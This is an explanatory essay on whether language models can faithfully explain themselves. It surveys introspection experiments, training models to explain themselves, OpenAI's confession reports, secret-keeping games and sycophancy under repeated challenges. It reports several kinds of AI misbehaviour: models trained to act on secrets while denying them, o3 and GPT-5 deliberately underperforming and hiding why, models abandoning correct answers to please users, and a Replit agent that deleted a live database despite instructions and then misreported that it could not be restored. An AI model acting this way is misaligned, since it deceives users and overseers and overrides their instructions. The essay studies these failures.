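Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that a language model can't explain how it produced an answer. When a user asks for an explanation, the software runs the model again to produce more text. A real explanation would have to draw on things like the training data, the model's parameters or its internal numbers. If the model can't access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them, however convincing it sounds. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

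Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. The lawyer took this as confirmation, even though the reply came from the same system that had invented the case.

Lindsey's "bread" experiment suggests that Sarkar's "cannot" is too strong, but much of the later evidence roughly fits his view. In Mayne's study, other models' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own, and in Karvonen's, models' explanations of their strange behaviour did not help observers.

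Sarkar thinks explanations can still be useful. People explain their decisions without mentioning neurons, and users mostly want to know whether an answer is correct and how to fix it if it isn't. Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept Sarkar's point about access and build on the idea that explanations can still be useful. They argue that researchers should judge explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions. For example, a model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. But they write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and want usefulness to complement faithfulness rather than replace it.

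That warning is too broad for their own example. A doctor who checks the evidence against the patient's records relies on the records, so it doesn't matter whether that evidence influenced the model. The warning does apply when someone relies on what an explanation claims about the model. A developer who read GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures might conclude that the model would never swerve when the numbers were equal, and would be wrong, as the next dilemma shows. To avoid that mistake, the developer needs to test the principle on other dilemmas before relying on it, but doesn't need a full account of how GPT-5.2 reached its first answer.

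## Asking models about a rule they were trained to follow

Testing GPT-5.2's stated principle on more dilemmas can show that the model doesn't follow it, but not what rule the model does follow, if any. Researchers can get around this by choosing a rule themselves and training a model to follow it. When they later ask the model about the rule, they can check its answer against the one they chose. Unlike a planted hint, which the model can reread in the conversation, a trained-in rule is stored only in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

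### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between two condos, Thor between two refrigerators, and so on. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, a computer drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the right choice was the option with the higher score:

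score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each w is a weight and each x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units can be added together.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and two condos are otherwise equal. The first has rescaled values of 0.9 for area and 0.5 for height, so it scores −54 + 40 = −14. The second has values of 0.2 and 0.3, so it scores −12 + 24 = 12. Macbeth therefore chooses the second, although it is smaller and has lower ceilings, which nobody could guess from what people usually want in a home.

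The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had them make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights those choices followed. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models saw pairs of options and had to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute without making a choice, so they had no earlier choices to infer the weights from. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the estimated weights.

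| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, reported by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained weights, reported after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained weights, after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other characters' weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other characters' weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

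The first two rows show the main result. Before this training, the models could only guess from common sense, which was nearly useless because the weights were random. After training on choices alone, they could report the weights moderately well. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²), so many individual reports were still far off.

For the third row, the models were trained on the correct weights for half of the characters and then reported on the other half. The correlation rose to about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Plunkett and colleagues give as the best result for people reporting on their own choices.

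The last two rows concern 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models had no training on these characters' choices and relied on their own ideas of what each would like. Training on reports helped here too, so the gain extended to preferences the experimenters hadn't instilled. But common sense can suggest which cereal a character would like, so it could have shaped both the choices and the reports. The extra training may also have taught the models how to use the scale, for instance by giving a negative number to an attribute that counts against an option. Comparing the reports with another model's guesses would have helped to test these explanations, as it did for the random weights.

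### What an outsider could have reported

A model's self-report would be worth more than an outsider's guess if the model had privileged access, meaning information that no outsider could get from the prompt and the output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares this access to hunger, which people can feel in themselves but only infer in others.

Binder and colleagues proposed a test of this in *Looking Inward* (2024), which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises. One model learns to predict its own behaviour, and a second model learns to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. If the first model does better, it may be using something the second lacks. In the experiments, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. However, Binder and colleagues acknowledged that a model could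 do this by working out its response internally and then describing it. That would use internal information but wouldn't explain why the model responds as it does.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) extends the comparison from a model's outputs to its internal workings. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) report in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that the 2025 paper found a model needs far fewer training examples to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

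*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song et al., 2025) sets a higher standard. It requires a model's report to be more reliable than any that a third party could produce with the same amount of computing or less. This is Nisbett and Wilson's standard with a limit on the third party's computing. Song and colleagues applied it to an earlier finding that a model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. As Aoki and colleagues describe the result, a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and one told to write a "factual" sentence reported a low one. A different model could make the same inference from the prompt and the sentence.

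Whether the reports about Macbeth pass depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. Someone who reads only the conversation in which the model reports its weights has no way to work them out independently, but someone who has seen 50 of the model's choices can estimate them with logistic regression on a laptop, which is how the experimenters got their answer key. So the reports show that the model has information that isn't in the prompt, but a third party who can observe the model's choices doesn't need the reports.

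Random weights are also an unusual thing to ask about. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 models could predict their ordinary behaviour on nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. The model's score was the correlation between the rates it predicted and the actual rates. The table gives averages across models and evaluations.

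| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

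Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself helped no more than asking about AI in general. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than for a generic agent. Larger recent models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

When models behave alike, a generic answer predicts each model's behaviour well, and self-knowledge can add little. On a test of academic ability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Behaviour varied most between models on two tests of whether models acting as agents violate policies, so these are the fairest tests of self-knowledge. On these, a model's answers about itself scored 0.11 and 0.22, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for its answers about AI in general. But other models' answers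 about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour about equally well, at 0.24 and 0.21, so the difference isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge. The models were shown only the start of each long interaction, however, so the task may have been too hard for anyone.

### Succeeding without looking inside

Some experiments try to guarantee privileged access by asking models directly about their internal numbers. In one design, a model reads labeled sentences and then predicts the label of a new one. The labels come from the model's internal numbers, so correct predictions seem to require access to those numbers. The sentences describe everyday acts, some of them morally wrong, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried".

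Singh and colleagues point out that such labels may also follow from something visible in the sentence. They trained simple classifiers on the representations of the input words before the model had processed them in context. For one kind of label, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. Another kind was closely related to whether the act was wrong. When they scrambled the labels used to define the internal pattern, so that the meaning of the sentence no longer revealed it, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

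They found the same problem in a test of conflicting beliefs. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads a prompt claiming that the capital is Rome, then has to predict how strongly its internal numbers favour each answer. Two models picked the correct level out of three 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names, such as "France" and "Rome", were correct 48% to 57% of the time and did slightly better in each comparison. These results show that the models could have succeeded without access to their internal numbers, but they don't prove that the models lacked that access.

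Lindsey's experiments avoid this weakness by changing only the model's internal numbers. In one, Lindsey tells the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" and asks whether one is present. Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so they repeated the experiment on open models. They also added trials with no injection but an odd prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X". Like Claude, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair number of real injections and rarely reported one on normal trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt was odd. When they could also answer "the prompt was manipulated", neither model could reliably tell injections from odd prompts.

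Their success may therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. A smoke alarm that also goes off for steam detects something real, but it is poor evidence of a fire. This explanation is harder to reconcile with Lindsey's "bread" experiment, which Singh and colleagues didn't repeat. In that experiment, interfering with the model made it less likely to call the word an accident. A general sense that something was wrong should, if anything, have made it more likely to.

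Before they call something introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model has more than privileged access and represents its own states as states, rather than merely being affected by them. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold could be very accurate without representing states in this way. An accurate rule of this kind would still be good enough for a user deciding whether to believe a report.

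### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

A user does have to worry about reports that are accurate but would stay the same if the thing they describe changed. Plunkett and colleagues say this could be true of the reports in their study. Training a model to choose small condos for Macbeth may also have trained it to say that Macbeth likes small condos, without the report drawing on whatever produces the choices. Researchers call this causal bypass.

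Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show that it happens with much simpler reports. They trained small open models to report a single internal number, such as how active one neuron was at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, reports on neurons in the later layers mostly did not change to match, so the model must have been inferring the usual value from other information.

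Replacing the values at random during training fixed much of this. The reports then followed the replacement values and were more accurate on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. The skill extended to words in new positions, but not to neurons or layers that the model wasn't trained on.

This check is harder for Macbeth's weights, because no single number inside the model represents his view of ceilings. Atkinson and colleagues looked instead for signs that the model uses the same machinery to choose and to report. They repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models, training them only on choices. After 1,000 training steps, the weights the 32-billion-parameter version used correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but the weights it reported correlated with those it used at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The smaller versions learned to choose about as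 well but never reported accurately. Two of them gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

As the reports improved, the information about preferences moved five or six layers earlier in the network, perhaps because it has to be available before the layers that put preferences into words. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, the 14-billion-parameter version couldn't report its weights after ordinary training, but it did markedly better when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

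Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a single new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's performance on the other returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

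This is the best evidence so far that a report about a trained rule can share a cause with the behaviour it describes, and it partly addresses the worry about causal bypass. It isn't meant to meet Singh's stricter condition. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is weak evidence about any one model. In this comparison, every accurate reporter was built on the 3,000-step model and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step model, so other differences between those two starting points may have contributed.

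### Trained to act on a fact and deny it

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, whereas the earlier models had no reason to hide their rules. One model gave advice that suited a woman, although the user had never mentioned gender. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. Other models gave hints about a secret word or followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal.

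Separate tests confirmed that the models used their secrets about as well as an ordinary model with the same information in its prompt. A second language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. With models like these, direct questions can fail where other audits succeed. Several other methods, some using only text and some using the models' internal numbers, made the auditor's guesses more accurate.

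The auditor had an easier job than a real auditor would, because it knew what kind of secret to look for. The denials also came from training, so we can't use them to estimate how often models deny things without such training. Cywiński and colleagues do mention one case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and then denied it when asked.

A confession can be just as misleading. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no hidden tendency trained into it still confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals when questioned. The wording of the question largely shaped those goals. An investigator who didn't know how the model had been trained might well have believed it.

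### Training models to explain themselves

If a model doesn't accurately report what influenced its answers, developers can try to train it to do so. This training is much more useful if the improvement extends to questions it didn't cover, because users will ask about influences that nobody anticipated.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, began with questions about single words. A model classified a text, such as "I hate waking up early", and then had to name the word that mattered most. To find the right answer, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the model's confidence in its classification fell:

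influence of a word = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the word).

Two models were trained to explain their classifications by naming the most influential word, blanking it out, or replacing it. As in Madsen's tests, an explanation passed if changing the text as the explanation indicated changed the model's classification.

The smaller model's pass rate for naming the key word in tweets rose from 12% to 30%. That is better than it sounds, because the classification of most tweets doesn't depend on one word. In a sample of the training data, even the most influential word changed the classification only 34% of the time. Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation, and fell in the other three.

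The gains carried over to some untrained questions. After the smaller model was trained to name a single word, its pass rate also rose from 22% to 45% when it could list any number of words. Training on one type of explanation also improved the others. For example, a model trained to name key words got better at editing a sentence to reverse its own answer. But all of these questions are about which words matter to a classification, and a human reader would also have picked "hate" as the key word.

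Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used less obvious influences. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is added, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. Its explanation should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer, and not otherwise. The score is the correlation between whether an added word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The test had equal numbers of words that changed the answer and words that didn't, so a model that always or never mentioned the added word would score 0.

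Cheah and colleagues first trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer yes or no when asked whether the added word had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3. But when the trained models explained their answers freely, they often wrote that the word hadn't affected their decision.

Rewarding the explanations themselves worked better. On questions with added words, Llama's explanations scored 0.54 and Qwen's 0.40. A model would score 0.54 if it mentioned the word in 77% of the cases where it mattered and 23% of the cases where it didn't. The improvement extended to new sets of questions with the same kind of added word.

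The effect of training barely extended to a new kind of influence. After training on added words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", equivalent to mentioning the opinion in 59% of the cases where it mattered and 41% of the others. Qwen showed no such effect, and training on opinions didn't help either model with added words. With about 2,000 test examples, 0.178 is unlikely to be sampling noise, but it could be specific to one training run. The results for models trained on opinions also need some caution, because the paper gives identical scores for its two training methods.

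Training may also change the behaviour that the explanations are meant to describe. Cheah and colleagues tested each model before training to determine which words affected its decisions, and they acknowledge that those decisions may have changed afterwards. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, predictions of that behaviour could improve, but the behaviour also changed, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. The improvements did not transfer broadly to other behaviours.

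An earlier method seems to have generalized much further. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives. But this training might simply make a model more likely to confess to a hidden objective, whether or not it has one.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a broader form of disclosure, tried on a larger model. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request and then, when prompted, writes a separate report called a confession. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore be rewarded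 both for its answer and for admitting that it cheated.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that the letter did not meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, that is a share of all cases, not just violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

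These tests differed from the training tasks, so the habit of confessing carried over to new situations. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. On most of the tests, training made the model more likely to say so plainly when it had misbehaved. Even before training, it rarely confessed to misbehavior that hadn't happened.

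Results got worse on one test, which told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50% and so gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the failed confessions, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but the confessions leave out the motive, which is what someone asking why a model answered as it did needs to know.

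Confessions were also less useful in many cases than the chain of thought when Barak and colleagues had another model look for the influence of hints and biases. They don't find this surprising, because a confession is about broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any. They also warn that a model might answer questions honestly and still leave out things that nobody knew to ask about.

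An outsider could work out much of what a confession contains. Anyone who counted the words in the letter, for example, could have written the same report. Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage when it confesses to its own answer, because it can draw on the internal numbers it computed while writing that answer. They propose testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's, but have not yet done so.

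## Twenty questions and repeated challenges: when asking produces the answer

When a model acknowledges that a letter has the wrong word count, it is describing text that already exists. But a user can also ask about something the model never settled, such as which city it assumed when it said to boil an egg for eight minutes. The model may name a city anyway, making the assumption only in response to the question.

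### An object that nobody chose

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object and sticks to it. The paper argues that a chatbot told to think of an object makes up each answer without having picked one, keeping it consistent with the earlier answers, and names an object that fits them all if the player gives up.

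Suppose there are only eight possible objects: a cat, an oak tree, a car, a guitar, a microwave, a toaster, a spoon and a mug.

| Question | Answer | Objects that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Is it alive? | No | Car, guitar, microwave, toaster, spoon, mug |
| Would you find it in a kitchen? | Yes | Microwave, toaster, spoon, mug |
| Does it run on electricity? | No | Spoon, mug |

The player gives up, and the model says it was thinking of a spoon. When the player regenerates that reply, the model says it was thinking of a mug. Both objects fit the answers it had given. If the model had answered "yes" to the third question, it would have ended up with a microwave or a toaster. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a web app for students, compares the game to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the object emerges from the questions.

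Shanahan and colleagues argue that the reveal could not change like this if the model had really thought of an object at the start. That is a little too strong, because the software picks words partly at random, so a model might hold one object in its internal numbers and still occasionally name another. A model that says "spoon" every time also need not have chosen a spoon at the start, since it may just tend to give that answer.

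*There is no one there*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a test devised by Gunnar Zarncke that removes the randomness. The model runs at temperature zero, so the same text should always get the same reply. The model says that it has secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100, and the experimenter then continues the conversation in two different ways. A Mistral model said in one continuation that its number was greater than 50. In the other, which began with a different question, it said the number was 50 or less. The two conversations were identical up to that question, so no single number can fit both replies. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same kind of result.

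The essay uses this to argue that language models aren't conscious. One commenter replied that a person would also fail the test if they woke with no memory of yesterday and read in a transcript that they had chosen a number. That is a fair objection to the argument about consciousness, but it doesn't justify the model's statement. Either the model hadn't chosen a number, or its later answers didn't depend on the one it had chosen.

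### Counting the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a simple piece of arithmetic. If an honest player has chosen a number from 1 to 10, exactly one of the questions "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on should get a "yes". Over many games, the rates must therefore add up to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

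They asked each question 200 times, always in a new conversation that already included a line in which the model said it had thought of a number. Seven models had a total of 0, so they denied each of the ten numbers in all 2,000 trials. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 came close to the right total, at 1.085, but it wasn't keeping to a number either. Its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20.

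A total far from 1 is good evidence that a model isn't following the rules, but a total near 1 is only weak evidence that it is, because a model that chose no number and said "yes" at random to one question in ten would also have a total near 1.

In a second game, the model is asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games, and its first contradiction came after about 75 questions on average. In a control, it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games, even when it was told the object at every step and given the correct rankings by weight, length and so on. Contradictions therefore don't show that a model had no object in mind, although Huang and colleagues mostly attribute them to the lack of a fixed object.

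Consistent answers don't show that a model had a secret word in mind. In a game similar to twenty questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model has to pick a secret word and loses as soon as it contradicts an earlier answer. A model could win without ever picking a word, by checking each new answer against the old ones.

### Does hidden reasoning help?

Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in a footnote that the problem is easy to fix. The model could record its object in an internal monologue that the player doesn't see, such as a chain of thought.

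In Huang's study, the benefit of writing out reasoning depended on the task. One test was a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then copies, moves and discards them as instructed. If it follows the steps, the last number left always matches one it set aside earlier. Models that didn't write out reasoning got the match in 0% to 26% of trials, while o3-mini got it in 96.7% and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150. But in the number-guessing game, o3-mini's total was 0.205 and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.64, both well short of 1.

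The trick is probably easier because the model can wait until the final question to choose four numbers in its reasoning, then work through every step and report the result. Neither test seems to have let the models write down a choice when they were first told to make one, because the conversation came with ready-made replies such as "Okay! I've got 4 numbers."

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, did give models that chance. Each model hosted a game of Hangman, in which it had to choose a secret word and tell the player which guessed letters were in it. After a few turns, the experimenters made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a specific candidate, using five words that fitted the game so far, including the revealed one. The model passed if it said "yes"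 to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. A second task worked the same way, with the model playing a patient who has a secret illness.

Every model wrote hidden reasoning. The software either discarded it after each turn, kept all of it, or had the model maintain a short private note. The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| | Hangman: discarded | Hangman: kept | Hangman: note | Patient: discarded | Patient: kept | Patient: note |
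|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 94 | 76 | 2 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 | 82 | 98 | 26 | 54 | 96 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 92 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 100 | 14 | 82 | 56 |

Keeping the reasoning helped enormously in Hangman. It helped less with the patient, and hardly at all for Qwen3-32B, so having a place to store a secret doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

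Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model can't play properly from the visible conversation alone, with one exception. Suppose the letters so far fit both "planet" and "magnet", and the player guesses P. The host must say yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "magnet". A model that sees only the conversation sees the same text in both cases, so it can't answer correctly in both. The exception is a model that plays "planet" in every game, which could answer consistently without storing anything. The scores in the "discarded" columns suggest that these models had no habit reliable enough to keep their answers consistent.

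In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried Hangman in the ordinary chat apps of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Gemini 3 showed a summary of its reasoning, in which it chose the word "GALAXY". When the player asked whether there was an A, its new reasoning was about the word "JUNGLE", and it said no. The model had chosen a word, but the choice was gone by the next turn, so it gave a false answer.

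ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, said it was thinking of a word, displayed five blanks for the letters and told the player that the word had no A. The experimenters then asked it to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation, and to admit it if it had no word. It replied that it had no word and had been role-playing. This was correct, but the question had asked for that admission, and anyone reading the chat could see that the word wasn't there.

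Whether a chatbot can keep a secret therefore depends on the software around the model. Where a Claude model can reuse its earlier reasoning, the developer's program sends that reasoning back in encrypted form, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, so a secret word could survive without the player seeing it. The word might be lost if the player changed models during the game. Anthropic explains elsewhere that Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so after a switch from Fable to Opus, the new model would have the partly filled row of blanks but not the word.

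### The first statement binds the later ones

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, measured what happens once a model has stated a choice. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run contained exactly the same text, so each model was in the same internal state each time and could not have chosen option 7 in one run and option 4 in another. When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

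The models could stick to a choice if the text contained one. Shkolnikov then let the model name an option and left that answer in the conversation, and the model's later answers matched it in about 99% of cases. When the prompt itself said "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", the models gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability.

The models' explanations followed the same pattern. After naming an option it had just drawn at random, a model gave reasons for it. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating such a report as evidence of an earlier choice. Another research group had repeatedly asked models about a secret they were supposed to be keeping and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model had no secret, and almost none when the prompt supplied one.

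The same can happen with an ordinary follow-up question. Suppose a model answers that an egg should boil for eight minutes, which applies equally well in London and Lisbon. If the user asks which city the model had in mind and it says London, it will probably treat the user as a Londoner for the rest of the conversation. If asked again, it will repeat "London" because the word is now in the transcript. This consistency is not evidence of how the model arrived at eight minutes.

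A better check is to make several copies of the conversation that stop at "eight minutes", and ask about the city once in each. If the answers are London, Lisbon and Chicago, the model had probably not settled on a city. If they are all London, the model may have already settled on London, or London may be the answer it gives most often anyway. When Huang's models said "yes" to a number, for example, it was disproportionately often seven. Asking the same question after an egg recipe that a person wrote would help to tell the two explanations apart, since a model that still answers London can't be remembering its own choice.

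A model can still have a settled assumption to report. Claude's invented melanoma diagnoses depended on the patient's description before anyone asked about it, and in Lindsey's "bread" experiment, the model's reply depended on an earlier internal state. But an answer can depend on one detail and leave many others open. A model can talk just as fluently about the details it never settled.

### "Are you sure?"

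A user who doubts an answer may challenge it without asking about any particular assumption. This gives the model a second chance to find a mistake, but also signals that the user expects one. A sycophantic model, one that defers to what the user seems to want, will change its answer whether or not it was wrong.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*, asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and then asked "Are you sure?" up to nine times. Its accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after the first challenge. In one example, they asked why Canada is part of the UK, and the model correctly chose the option that Canada is independent. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised for the confusion and chose the option that Canada is part of the UK.

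About 32.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong, and about 12.5% from wrong to right. If both figures are shares of all the questions, GPT-3.5 changed about 46% of its right answers to wrong ones (32.5/70) and corrected about 42% of its wrong ones (12.5/30), so the challenge was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one.

Accuracy also stayed at around 45% through the later rounds. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers already in the conversation made further wrong answers more likely. A model's apology for a right answer may therefore influence its later answers in much the same way as naming a city does.

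The FlipFlop experiment, which Laban and colleagues published in 2023, found a similar effect in ten models. On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time when challenged, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) took problems that ChatGPT had solved correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user who believed a wrong solution and argued for it. One problem was how many slices each of four friends gets from seven pizzas cut into eight slices each. ChatGPT calculated 56/4 = 14. The simulated user claimed that seven pizzas make 14 slices in total, and that each friend therefore gets four. ChatGPT replied "You are correct!" and apologised.

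ChatGPT gave up the right answer in 22% to more than 70% of cases, depending on the set of problems. Uncertainty can't fully explain this, because ChatGPT still gave up the right answer 35% of the time on school maths problems it had solved in all nine extra attempts.

These models are long out of date, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the weaknesses in the study designs still matter. Wang and colleagues challenged only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Jo's follow-up about the car wash came only after wrong answers, which is the opposite problem.

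### Telling correction from deference

The way to separate the two is to challenge right and wrong answers equally often, in the same words, and compare how often the model changes them:

discrimination = P(change | first answer wrong) − P(change | first answer right).

Like Li and colleagues' selectivity, this score is 0 for a model that treats both cases alike. A model that changes 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 0.5.

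Even that model could mislead a user. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the user challenges every answer. It changes six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones. If all six wrong answers become right, only six of the 15 changes are corrections, and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. When a model is more accurate to begin with, a challenge can fix fewer mistakes and spoil more right answers.

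A model may also change its answer by chance, rather than because it corrected an error or deferred to the user. Shkolnikov showed models a short record, such as an equipment log, and asked a yes-or-no question about it. When the sampling settings left the false answer possible, about one reply in five was false, even though the true answer was usually more probable. A model that gives a false answer this way may give the true one on the next turn simply because it samples again. Asking the original question several times in new conversations shows how often to expect the answer to change without any challenge.

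It also helps to ask the second question without expressing doubt. When Krishna and colleagues repeated the original question instead of asking "Are you sure?", GPT-3.5 abandoned fewer right answers and its accuracy was significantly higher. This suggests that the hint of disapproval, rather than answering twice, caused much of the damage.

All of these checks require knowing the correct answer, and a user who asks about an assumption seldom does. Suppose a model denies having assumed that the user lives near sea level, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model then says that it did. The model may be correcting itself or just giving in, and asking a third time won't show which. The user can at least reword the prompt to test whether altitude affects the answer.

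### A database that could be restored

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent, a model that can write and run programs. He reported that the agent had deleted a live database despite an instruction to make no changes. The agent also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier version, could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

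The agent could see its own commands in the transcript, so it could report that it had deleted the database. But whether the data could be recovered depended on what Replit's servers had saved, which a model can't find out by examining its own reasoning. It needs documentation that covers the case or the result of an attempted rollback. The false reply suggests that the agent had neither or didn't use them.

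Asking the agent "Are you sure?" might have changed its answer to the correct one. But without new information about the backups, the second answer would have been as much of a guess as the first, and Lemkin would still have had to run the rollback to find out.
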